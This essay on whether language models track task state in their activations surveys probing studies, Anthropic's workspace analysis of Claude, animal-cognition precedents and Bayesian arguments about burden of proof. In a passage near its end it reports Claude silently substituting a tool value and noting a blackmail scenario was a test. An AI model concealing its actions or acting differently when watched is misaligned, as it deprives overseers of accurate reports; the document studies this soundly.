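A researcher can write out the whole state of a chess or Othello game before training a probe and then check every square, but ordinary text comes with no such list. If a story opens with Maria putting the milk away and leaving for work, the state might include where the milk is, whether Maria is at home, whether her brother saw her put it away and whether the front door is locked. Which of these matter depends on how the story continues, so if a probe fails to find one, the model may not have needed it. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by inventing small worlds in words, with a few boxes, drinks or relatives, so that they know every fact. It is unclear how far the results extend to a novel or a court file.

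### Combining swaps in pairs

The experiments in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* are the most similar to the game experiments. Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some already pretrained on ordinary text, on 900,000 sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the objects' current order.

They worked out beforehand what several procedures would look like from inside the network. If a model applied one rearrangement per layer, its vectors after layer 10 would contain the right order for only about the first ten steps. If it combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, its reach would double with each layer. The vector at step *t* after layer *l* would then hold the combined effect of the last 2ˡ rearrangements:

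$$h_{t,l}=a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t$$

Here each *a* is one rearrangement. Seven layers would cover 128 steps, more than any training sequence had.

The accuracy of linear probes grew roughly exponentially with depth, as pairing predicts. To check which activations the models used, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations for part of the sequence at one layer. The amount they had to restore to recover the original answer also fitted pairing. They found no evidence of step-by-step updating.

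Some models also used a shortcut, computing in their early layers whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. They used a form of pairing for the rest. With three objects, knowing whether the number is odd or even leaves three of the six orders. That alone doesn't help locate a single coin, because after an odd number of swaps a coin that started under B can still be under any of the three cups.

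A model's mistakes reveal whether it uses the shortcut. Models with and without it are nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then get much worse. In a model with the shortcut, the full order goes wrong at a shorter length than the odd-or-even part does, while in a model without it both fail together. After matching these patterns to the internal evidence, Li, Guo and Andreas classified further models from their answers alone, so probing a few models made it possible to interpret the behaviour of others.

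As with pairing in the cup game, such a model has no record of the current order until the run of swaps reaches back to the start of the text. But the model was trained to give the current order after every step, which ordinary text doesn't require, and the researchers leave open whether models use the same procedure for situations described in language.

### Looking facts up when a question comes

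When a text names its objects, a model can use a method that takes less computation: it leaves each fact at the word where it was stated and fetches it when needed. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this method in Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one of their stories, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes hers contains.

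They propose that the model marks each character, container and drink by its order of mention. At the word "coffee", the activations hold the marks for the second character and the second container. The question brings up the same marks, and the model matches them to find "the second drink", then fetches the word "coffee".

The evidence comes from copying activations between stories. A second story mentioned the characters in the opposite order and used new drinks, so that its answer was "tea", the first drink it mentioned. The researchers copied the vector at the final token from this story into the first one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original story. At that depth, the copied vector evidently held an address,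 "the first drink", which the model used to look up the drink in the original story.

If the story also says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses another marker to look up what she did and add it to what Bob believes. This comes close to an explicit representation, since the record exists before the question appears and the answer depends on it. However, the facts in these stories never change once stated. The same is true of the statements that the propositional probes of Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) read from activations, such as which person has which job. Tang and colleagues group that work with studies of how models link one named thing to another, and note that none of those studies dealt with operations that change the state.

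Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found similar results for family relations in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. They gave 11 open models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They then replaced a model's activations at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a text about another family. The model answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so the family relations stayed the same when the name changed. The models mainly stored the two stated relations, and worked out that Carol was Alice's granddaughter when a question required it.

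Tang and colleagues, who had found that models gather a box's contents only once the text names the box, also studied how CodeLlama-13B handles changes such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Probes detected a removal signal at both the word "jar" and the box number. Erasing the signal at "jar" brought the jar back into the model's answers, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model therefore seems to treat the jar as removed from any box, not just Box 2. Probes can decode the more accurate signal, which ties the removal to Box 2, but the model apparently doesn't use it.

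The crude rule is always right on the standard test, where no two objects share a name. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples of each of three kinds of text on which the rule should fail. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the mark in CodeLlama corrected the mistake.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B wrong | Llama-3.1-70B wrong | CodeLlama mistakes repaired |
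|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% | 66% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and one pill goes | 56% | 27% | 73% |
| Removes the peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% |

Someone could have thought of these tests without looking inside the model, since putting a peach back is a simple idea. But nobody had included them, and the internal analysis showed where to look. The low repair rate for the peach makes sense because the model also has to get the order of the two operations right.

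The task may also determine which facts a model represents. Li, Cao and Cheung, in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024), used a planning task in which an agent moves along a row of containers, picking things up and putting them down to reach a target arrangement. In one example, the agent stands at a basket that holds a letter it needs. To choose the best next action, the agent only needs to know that the letter is the next object and that it is in this basket. Predicting the effect of every possible action would also require knowing what is in the other containers, including a coat and a crown that the plan doesn't involve.

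Fine-tuning raised the success rate of Llama-2-13B on the main version of this task from 3% to 88%, and that of Mistral-7B from 2% to 92%. Probes of the models that did well recovered facts about the plan better than the full state of the world. Li, Cao and Cheung think this reconciles earlier results, in that probes found disc colours in Othello models because the moves depend on them, and struggled where the task didn't require the facts they were looking for. Li, Cao and Cheung add that most of an Othello board can be worked out from its legal moves alone, so finding the board doesn't show that a model keeps more than it needs. Their claim about legal moves may be too strong, since Vafa, Chang and colleagues found that when an Othello model got the board wrong, the wrong board often had exactly the right legal moves.

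A more serious limitation is that these probes read only the vector at the latest token. The coat's location could still be encoded at the word "coat", where attention can retrieve it. The experiment shows what the latest vector encodes when the model chooses an action, which may be much less than what the model can recover.

### Silent contents in Claude

Each of these probes looked for facts that a researcher had chosen in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method that needs no such list, which Anthropic applied to its own Claude models. (Nobody outside the company could have done so, because the weights are private.) A small change to a vector at layer ℓ shifts the vectors in the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. Anthropic's researchers averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

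$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying an activation vector by this matrix and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The researchers call this readout the *Jacobian lens* and the part of the activations it captures a *workspace*, after a theory of consciousness in neuroscience.

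When Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with no written working, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Edits to the activations confirmed that models use such intermediate results. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 prompts made the expected new answer the top prediction in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The models do take these intermediate steps without writing them down, but the steps belong to a single calculation. In the arithmetic example, 42 replaces 21 at a later layer of the same token, while the situation in the text stays the same.

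Another experiment does involve a state that changes as the text goes on, the number of characters so far in the current line. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have used something like a running count. Yet the lens showed no numbers, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the count, the lens did show numbers, and the same edit changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked for the count's first letter, it changed the answer from "F" to "S". The pattern held across eleven passages.

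So the model used a running state that the lens didn't detect, and the state became detectable when a question required the model to express it in words. Someone who had applied this method only to the line breaks might have concluded that the model kept no count.

While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. Exchanging it for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the researchers asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still did so in fluent Spanish. A fact can therefore be decodable in the same form during two tasks and affect the output in only one.

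The workspace is probably too small to hold a detailed task state. About 25 of the lens's directions are active at a time. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read were present at any comma, and one or two at any single layer. The readout is also a loose collection of words, so it might contain "jar", "peach" and "two" without showing which object is in Box 2. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge this, and they point out that the workspace doesn't have to carry the state forward because the model can attend to earlier tokens. That agrees with the experiments on open models, in which facts stayed at the positions where the text stated them.

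According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), removing the workspace's strongest contents left Claude fluent and able to extract facts from a passage, but its multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. This is evidence that combining facts depends on the workspace more than storing them does.

### Roles and categories

Some other recent results can sound like evidence of state tracking when they concern something else. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a network's vectors record which word plays which role in the input. Their formula gives each word a vector *f* and each role, such as subject or verb, a vector *r*:

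$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, so "cats" as a subject and "cats" as an object get different codes. The researchers fitted the formula to a network's vectors, replaced those vectors with the formula's results, and found that the network's behaviour changed little, if at all. This held for seven large language models, from GPT-2-XL to GPT-OSS-20b.

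They also edited roles. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. According to press coverage in The Insider, such edits succeeded 90% of the time on average, and the largest loss from using the formula was 2.36%, on arithmetic.

This is strong evidence about how models encode what they read, and the edits are evidence that models use these encodings. But for a cup text, a perfect encoding of this kind could be "A and B" in the role of first swap, "B and C" in the role of second swap, and so on, which is the same list that the list program keeps. A model needs this list to find the coin, but the list doesn't include the coin's location.

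*Plausibility* is further from task state. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), a study from Brown University, examined how models represent probable events (such as chilling a drink with ice), improbable events, impossible events and inconceivable events. It found that the representations reflect human judgments of plausibility. Like the map that Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2, this is general knowledge about the world, learned in training. It helps a model predict a story but doesn't track what has happened in it. For example, "The coin is now under cup A" is equally plausible after any list of swaps, but whether it is true depends on the swaps.

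### State in written reasoning

Much of the difficulty disappears when a model writes out its reasoning, because the state is then in the text, as it was when GPT-3 wrote down each arrangement in the ball game. Writing also lets the model do more computation before it answers, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers but runs through all of them again for each token it writes.

There is some internal evidence that writing out steps matters. In CodeLlama, the removal mark at the box number got weaker as the list of operations grew, and Tang and colleagues suggest that written steps help by shortening the stretch over which the model must rely on such marks. Anthropic's researchers found that removing the workspace's strongest contents did substantially less harm to Sonnet 4.5's answers on a set of maths problems when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They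 interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

Researchers can also train a model to describe the situation on request. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) gave models the underlying state during training, and a text prompt could then elicit that state without a probe. This training improved both state tracking and the quality of the generated text.

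A written state is good evidence of how the model reached its answer only if the model relied on it. In a small world, one can easily check that the state is correct by running a simulator alongside the model. Testing whether the model relied on the state requires an intervention, but editing the text is enough, so no access to the weights is needed. For example, where the model has written "the coin is now under C", one can change "C" to "A", let the model go on to "Swap A and B", and see whether it now writes "B".

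If the model doesn't follow the altered position, the result is harder to interpret. It may have worked out the position again from the original swaps, which are still in view, or its training may lead it to correct obvious mistakes. Sonnet 4.5 often corrects them. When Anthropic's researchers started its reply with a clearly wrong answer, it went on to argue for that answer only 3% of the time. Deleting the earlier swaps would force the model to use the written position, but the test would no longer show what the model does when it has both the swaps and the written position.

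*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also gives reasons not to treat a model's text as a complete record. In one audit of Opus 4.6, a tool returned a wrong value and the model used the correct one without mentioning the substitution, so anyone reconstructing the state from the transcript would have had the wrong number. Around that point the lens showed "hiding" and "secret". In another case, the lens showed "fake" and "injection" as Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, and the model's reply ignored those results.

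The same research also placed Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone. In 71% of runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", the figure fell to 3%. Those written remarks therefore depended on an internal representation with matching content. Written reasoning can reflect internal representations in this way and still leave things out.

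These audits concern secrets, tests and deception, not where an object is, and a model may be more likely to leave something out on those subjects than in a list of swaps. For task state, the difficulty of the task without a written record is a better guide to how far to trust that record. If a model gives the right answer to three swaps at once, its written steps may add nothing, and it could write them to fit an answer it already had. If it fails on forty swaps when it must answer immediately but succeeds when it writes each position down, the writing must have helped. Editing the positions would then show whether their content mattered or the model only needed more tokens.

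### Simulating an environment

Behavioural tests can go further and ask a model to act as the environment by predicting what happens after each action. In this work, "world model" means a predictor of how actions change a situation, and the term implies nothing about activations. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* describes tests in five text-based environments, including household chores, a simulated laboratory and an online shop.

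Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, predicted the next state of the household correctly 77% of the time after seeing three examples. That accuracy is less useful for plans with many steps, because if errors were independent, ten predictions in a row would all be right only about 7% of the time. After fine-tuning on records of real interactions, two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, exceeded 99% on the household tasks and reached about 98.6% in the laboratory, but only about 70% in TextWorld's narrative puzzles. Under the same assumption, a model with 99% accuracy would get ten predictions in a row right about 90% of the time.

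In the structured environments, plans that an agent made inside the simulation succeeded in the real environment more than 90% as often as plans made through direct interaction. This is good evidence that the outputs track the state over many steps, but not that the model carries the state forward internally.

These scores are for older models, and none come from tests on very long inputs, where even Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models fell to chance accuracy at tracking swaps.

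In the online shop, the same measure of planning success averaged only about 70% and varied a lot between agents. It rose to nearly 100% when each simulation started with real observations from the shop. Much of the error therefore seems to have come from missing information about what the shop sold, which is part of the state but can't be worked out from a customer's clicks.

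## Who has to prove what

Anyone can test how well Claude predicts the next state of a household or an online shop, but only Anthropic can examine the activations behind those predictions. Some people think we should assume the model relies on shortcuts until someone finds a representation of the state in its activations. Others think that if a model answers well, we should credit it with representing the state, as we would a person. The choice of default matters most when the evidence is incomplete, as it nearly always is for large models.

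### Simpler explanations first

In the 1890s the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain what it does. Millière and Buckner suggest an AI version of this rule, which is known as Morgan's canon. Here the simpler explanation is something like Block's machine, which looks up its replies. Anyone who claims that a model represents the task state would then have to show that retrieval can't explain its answers, while sceptics wouldn't have to show that it does.

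Past cases in machine learning make this reasonable. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls a network that learned to classify photos of skin lesions and treated rulers as a sign of cancer, because photos with rulers were more likely to show malignant lesions. Another model seemed very good at judging whether one sentence implies another, but researchers found in 2019 that it relied on clues such as how many words the two sentences shared. A third system played Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle up or down by a few pixels.

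Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* adds the older case of Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. A 1904 study concluded that his abilities were genuine. By 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse was using small changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping.

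These cases are good reasons for suspicion, but weaker reasons for demanding internal evidence. Pfungst tested the horse by changing the conditions, without examining its brain, and the researchers who exposed the word-overlap and Breakout shortcuts also changed the conditions. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a similar demand by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who want severe tests of the claim that deep networks recognise objects the way people do. A severe test is one the claim would probably fail if it were false. Matching people's accuracy on photographs is not a severe test, because a network could do so by different means.

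For large language models, Millière and Buckner want more than severe behavioural tests. In one experiment they discuss, researchers showed GPT-4 the program for a text game and asked it to write one for a different task, such as building a campfire. The new program ran in 28% of cases, and in 57% when GPT-4 could see the error messages and correct itself. Millière and Buckner call this "very tentative evidence" that the model represents how objects in the game interact, and say that confirming it would take a close analysis of the model's activations. Outsiders can't do that analysis on a model whose weights are private.

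If showing that a model represents the state of a task strictly required probing its activations, no result on a closed model could ever show it. A 100% success rate on much harder games would bring outsiders no closer than the 28% rate did. That can't be right, because the better result rules out many more shortcuts. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, take a more flexible view, recommending both carefully designed behavioural experiments and interventions on activations. They think that together these can help settle whether a model has the ability its answers suggest.

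Morgan's canon also needs a ranking of explanations from lower to higher, and for task state the ranking isn't obvious. A cup program with one variable is far simpler than a table with 59,049 rows, so someone who wants the simplest explanation of perfect answers should prefer the variable. But the alternating sum is also short and always right, and the canon doesn't favour either one. The canon has most force when a crude rule, such as repeating the last cup named, fits all the answers collected so far. Better tests soon produce answers that such a rule doesn't fit.

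### Tolman's rats

The best-known precedent for the opposite view also comes from animal research. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains that psychologists in the 1940s agreed that rats reached the goal of a maze sooner and with fewer errors after practice, but disagreed about why. One school held that the rats had only learned to connect each stimulus with a response, while Edward Tolman thought they had learned something more like a map.

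In 1946, Tolman's group used the Sunburst maze to test whether rats learn a map or only a series of turns. Rats first learned a roundabout path to food. The researchers then blocked that path and opened 18 new ones, arranged like the rays of the sun, one of which led almost straight to where the food had been. A rat that had learned only a series of turns would have no reason to prefer that path. In 1948 Tolman wrote that "something like a field map of the environment gets established in the rat's brain". Place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, were not discovered until 1971. *Spatialization of Time in the Entorhinal-Hippocampal System* presents them as the neurophysiological support for his idea.

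Tolman credited rats with maps 23 years before anyone found the cells, which seems a reason not to require a probe for a chess model, but the evidence from his maze is mixed. The same review states that most of the rats chose correctly, but only 19 of 53 (36%) did. That was still far above chance, and only nine took the next most popular path. Other researchers mostly failed to repeat the result. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) collected 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, and found that animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32% they preferred paths next to the one they had trained on, and in 26% they had no preference.

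Several of the successes are also doubtful. One involved four blind rats. In others, human participants were heading for a visual cue. Tolman had placed a lamp behind the food, so his rats may have been heading for the light, although later studies rarely found that animals did this. Duvelle and Grieves add that studies of brain lesions and of cells that track head direction undermine the idea that choosing the shortcut in this maze depends on a map.

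It isn't clear that Tolman was making a claim about the inside of a rat. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore (2025) argues that the maps were metaphors, and sometimes diagrams, for the causes of behaviour. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, whose 1978 book established the modern theory, wrote that Tolman's maps, unlike theirs, did not seem intended as "existing within the brain". Tolman later called his models "merely an aid to thinking". His phrase about a "field map" in the rat's brain is hard to reconcile with this reading, though Delmore points out that a "field map" was a kind of diagram Tolman had been drawing since the early 1930s.

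So the place cells supported Tolman's general idea but didn't fix the weaknesses of his most famous experiment. His behavioural evidence justified looking for a map but was too weak to show that one guided the rats' choices. Repeating the experiment with variations would have helped most in 1946. This is much easier with a language model, because a researcher can reset it and give it thousands of versions of the same problem, while a rat can face the Sunburst maze for the first time only once.

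### The same standard for people

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics judge machines against a flattering picture of human beings, a bias he calls *anthropofabulation*. The bias has a precedent in animal research, where psychologists compared infants sitting on a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers behind Plexiglas, and concluded that the chimpanzees lacked an ability. Buckner thinks researchers have to guard against crediting a creature with too little as carefully as they guard, under Morgan's canon, against crediting it with too much.

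One complaint he answers is that nobody can see how a neural network reaches its decisions. People can't see how they reach their own either. In patients whose two brain hemispheres no longer communicate, experimenters can show the right hemisphere an instruction to get up and walk. The patient gets up, and the left hemisphere, which produces most speech and never saw the instruction, gives a reason such as wanting a Coke from the kitchen. Ordinary people do something similar in "choice blindness" experiments. They choose one option, receive another after a distraction, and often explain in detail why they chose the one they are holding.

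Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that when a system converses coherently and knowledgeably, we should credit it with a mind until we find a specific reason not to. Failing a test can be such a reason. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect memorised answers. But a failure counts against an ability only if lacking the ability best explains the failure. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, so the mistake shows little about whether they can count. Similarly, the chess models that broke down once a game passed 150 moves may not have lost track of the board.

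That is sound advice about failures. But Grzankowski and colleagues restrict the default itself to mental states that we can understand in undemanding terms, such as knowledge and belief. Suppose a woman watches a street performer hide a coin under one of three cups and shuffle them, and then she points to the right cup. We say that she knew where the coin was. We don't say that some group of her neurons held its position after the fifth swap, because she might have reconstructed the whole sequence at the end. Equal treatment would let us say that a model knows where the coin is, but it would leave open whether the woman or the model explicitly represents the coin's position halfway through.

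We can at least guess how the woman follows the cups, because she is built much like us and we know how we would follow them ourselves. We can't guess this way about a transformer, because it isn't built like us.

### Poor behaviour, good access

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, take a middle view. They accept that on many theories a belief doesn't require any particular internal state, and that psychologists long studied people without looking inside their heads. They argue for looking inside language models on practical grounds, because a model's behaviour is poor evidence of its beliefs and researchers have nearly perfect access to its internals. To find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can let her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar and may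 not want it. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did no long-term planning and that their behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. But researchers can read every activation, change any of them, and start again from the same state.

They then set four requirements for an internal representation of truth, each a matter of degree. *Accuracy* means that readings from the activations are mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer. *Coherence* means that the readings are consistent with each other. For example, if one reading places the cup to the right of the dog, another should place the dog to the left of the cup. *Uniformity* means that one decoding method works across subjects, from cities to numbers. *Use* means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output.

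Herrmann and Levinstein require all four criteria because a probe can meet one or two of them by tracking something other than truth. Earlier researchers had used only accuracy to train probes to tell true statements from false ones, on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is not enough either, because what most Westerners believe could also form a consistent set of statements, so a probe that tracks popular opinion would pass.

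Most of this applies easily to the coin. A probe for its position should be correct after the fifth swap and should never put the coin under two cups at once, and editing the activations it identifies should change the final answer. Herrmann and Levinstein say that use is easier to test for a game board than for beliefs, because the rules of the game determine what should change, whereas a false belief could affect a model's output in many ways, depending on the model's goal.

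Uniformity fits less well. A model might track coins in one way and chess pieces in another, and both could be good records. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that depends on the available methods, so better tools could turn a failure into a pass without any change to the model. That dependence is fine if the question is what researchers can usefully measure, but it seems odd if the question is what the model contains.

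The first half of their argument, that models offer little behaviour to interpret, is no longer true in general and has held up less well than the second. Language models now work as agents on software projects that take many hours, running programs, reading the results and changing their plans. Experimenters can also use an agent's choices in place of the bets, by offering it two goals and seeing which one it pursues, as Richens and colleagues did to extract transition probabilities. Millière and Buckner think many such systems arguably meet the philosopher Patrick Butlin's standard for agency, because they change what they do in response to feedback to achieve their goals better, even though designers usually choose the goals.

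A long run of successful work is weaker evidence of an internal record than it looks, because a coding agent that needs to know whether it has already changed a file can open the file. Brooks's robots likewise looked at the world again instead of remembering it. To learn what the model itself keeps track of, an experimenter would have to take away the files and notes, which would make the task something like the cup game again. The success of agents therefore weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's first premise a lot for claims about what a system can do, but only a little for claims about its activations.

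Whether the second premise holds depends on who is studying the model. An outsider who studies Claude can observe plenty of its behaviour but has no access to its activations, which is almost the reverse of the situation Herrmann and Levinstein described.

### An example with invented numbers

People who disagree about the burden of proof often agree on more than they realise, and putting numbers on the evidence makes this visible. Take a model that writes routes through a city, and let *U* be the claim that it uses a record of the current intersection. A piece of evidence *E* changes the odds on *U* according to Bayes' rule:

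$$\frac{\Pr(U\mid E)}{\Pr(\text{not }U\mid E)}=\frac{\Pr(U)}{\Pr(\text{not }U)}\times\frac{\Pr(E\mid U)}{\Pr(E\mid \text{not }U)}$$

Suppose a probe for the intersection succeeds 95% of the time if the model uses a record of the intersection, and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The second figure is high because networks often hold information that they never use. Suppose also that the model handles unexpected detours 90% of the time if it uses the record, and 10% of the time if it doesn't. These numbers are invented, but linear probes did do well on the Manhattan models that failed on detours.

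From even odds, a successful probe raises the probability of *U* to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. Success on the detours alone raises it to 90%. If the two results are independent, together they multiply the odds by 14.25 and raise the probability to 93%. The table also includes two other kinds of evidence and shows the results for a sceptic who applies Morgan's canon by starting at 10%.

| Evidence | Chance if the model uses the state | Chance if it doesn't | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
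|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes ordinary routes | 0.99 | 0.80 | 55% | 12% |
| Probe succeeds | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 15% |
| Probe succeeds with strict controls | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% | 25% |
| Survives detours | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% | 50% |
| Probe succeeds and model survives detours | 0.855 | 0.06 | 93% | 61% |

The strength of a test depends on the ratio between its chance of success when the model uses the state and its chance when the model doesn't. Even the plain probe is stronger evidence than watching the model complete ordinary routes, since nearly any decent model would do that. To be stronger evidence than the detour test, a probe that succeeds 95% of the time when the model uses the state would have to succeed less than about 10.5% of the time when it doesn't. Even with strict controls, a probe can't rule out that the model holds the state but ignores it, whereas an edit can. If changing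 the recorded intersection has an 80% chance of changing the route as the street map predicts when the model uses the record, and a 5% chance when it doesn't, then seeing that change is enough to raise the probability that the model uses the record from 50% to 94%.

It also matters whether the probe and the detour test are independent. Suppose the probe succeeds on 90% of the models that survive detours without using the record, because whatever gets them through the detours also makes the intersection easy to read. After the detour test, a successful probe raises the probability that a model uses the record only from 90% to 90.5%.

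The burden of proof in this calculation depends on the starting odds and on how sure someone wants to be before saying that the model uses the state. Someone who starts at even odds and wants 95% confidence needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 19. Someone who starts at 10% needs evidence that multiplies them by 171 to reach the same confidence. Both can therefore read the same probe result correctly and disagree about whether it is enough.

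### Why a failed search counts for less

A failed probe is strong evidence that a model doesn't use the state only if the researcher knows which layer, token and labels to use. With the numbers above, a probe has a 5% chance of failing if the model uses the state and a 40% chance if it doesn't, so a failure lowers the probability that the model uses the state from 50% to 11%. That is a much bigger shift than a success produces. But the 5% figure assumes that the researcher already knows where and how to probe, and a researcher searching for an unknown record doesn't. In Othello, a linear probe for black and white discs failed on a model that recorded them as "mine" and "theirs".

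A realistic search for a record of the task's state might have a 50% chance of finding one that exists and, with good controls, a 5% chance of seeming to find one that doesn't. If we start with 50% confidence that the record exists, a success raises that to 91%, while a failure lowers it only to 34%. Failure is weaker evidence because the record could be elsewhere in the network or in a form the search didn't test for.

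Five independent searches that all fail would lower a 50% probability that the model represents the state to about 4%. In practice the searches aren't independent, because five layers probed with the same wrong labels will all fail together. Running five searches also raises the probability of at least one false success from 5% to 23%. Starting from 50%, someone who learns only that at least one of the five searches succeeded should end up at about 81%. If exactly one succeeded, the figure drops to about 43%, because the four failures are evidence against a representation. It therefore helps to know how many layers and labels a researcher tried.

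Psychologists have the same problem with infants. Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't understand that it still exists. Many later researchers think babies do understand this but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements. The failure to search is therefore weak evidence that babies lack this knowledge.

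Failing to find something can be strong evidence that it isn't there if the search would almost certainly have found it. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and then reached for the helper. In 2012 a second group pointed out that the climber had bounced at the top only when it got help. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the infants showed no preference. The argument continued until 2024, when 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference. That result is strong evidence because the study was large enough to detect a preference as strong as the original.

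A researcher can get a similar assurance by trying the same probing method on a network that definitely keeps the record, such as one trained to print the coin's position after every swap. If the method finds the record there, its failure to find one in another network is stronger evidence that the record is absent.

### Which evidence for which purpose

How much evidence someone needs, and what kind, also depends on how they will use the answer. A behavioural test is enough to predict how well a model will perform on more inputs of the same kind. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 new cup texts drawn at random from some range of lengths and wordings. If its true error rate on such texts were 0.3%, it would have only a 5% chance of doing that well, so the true rate is probably lower. A probe would add almost nothing to this estimate.

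The same test doesn't show what will happen with texts outside that range. Predicting failure in new conditions requires testing new conditions. Choosing them is difficult, but knowing something about how the model works helps. Mitchell and her colleagues gave grid puzzles to several 2025 reasoning models and asked them to state the rule they had used. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. For a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, one model gave a rule based on the sizes of the numbers that stood for colours. An obvious next test would be to renumber the colours. The researchers learned about this rule from the model's words, so evidence about a model's method needn't come from its activations. Activations can suggest tests that nobody had thought of, as they did with CodeLlama's crude way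 of removing objects from boxes, but one still has to run the test to show the failure.

Explaining a model's mechanism takes more than predicting its behaviour. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on neuroscience and machine learning, argues that prediction can't completely replace explanation. One can predict that the drug L-DOPA will ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease without knowing why it does. Likewise, perfectly predicting a model's answers in the cup game doesn't show whether the model uses a variable or an alternating sum. Behaviour can narrow the possibilities, as the errors of the transformers that learned shortcuts did, but somebody has to find and edit the activations to say which ones carry the coin's position and what depends on them. Edits can also explain mistakes. Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether a model that wrongly writes a plural verb has internally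 marked its subject as plural, and whether correcting the mark corrects the verb.

Herrmann and Levinstein want internal evidence most for monitoring models at work. They imagine a language model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire and justifies its choices. The model may have relied on race or gender while giving other reasons, and an operator who sees only those reasons can't tell. The coin task doesn't have this problem, because a ten-line program can check every answer. A monitor is useful where nobody knows the right answer in advance, and it has to work there on subjects that the researchers never trained it on. That makes uniformity essential for a monitor, though it matters little for deciding whether one model tracks one coin.

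The evidence is also thinnest for monitoring a model through its activations. Probes that failed when someone added the word "not" would be poor monitors for a job interview. A monitor could also read a fact correctly from activations that play no part in the decision. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that internal monitoring isn't always necessary, for instance when a system reports its own uncertainty reliably. A customer who has only the outputs can't run such a monitor, so she has to rely on the company that holds the weights or stick to tasks whose results she can check.
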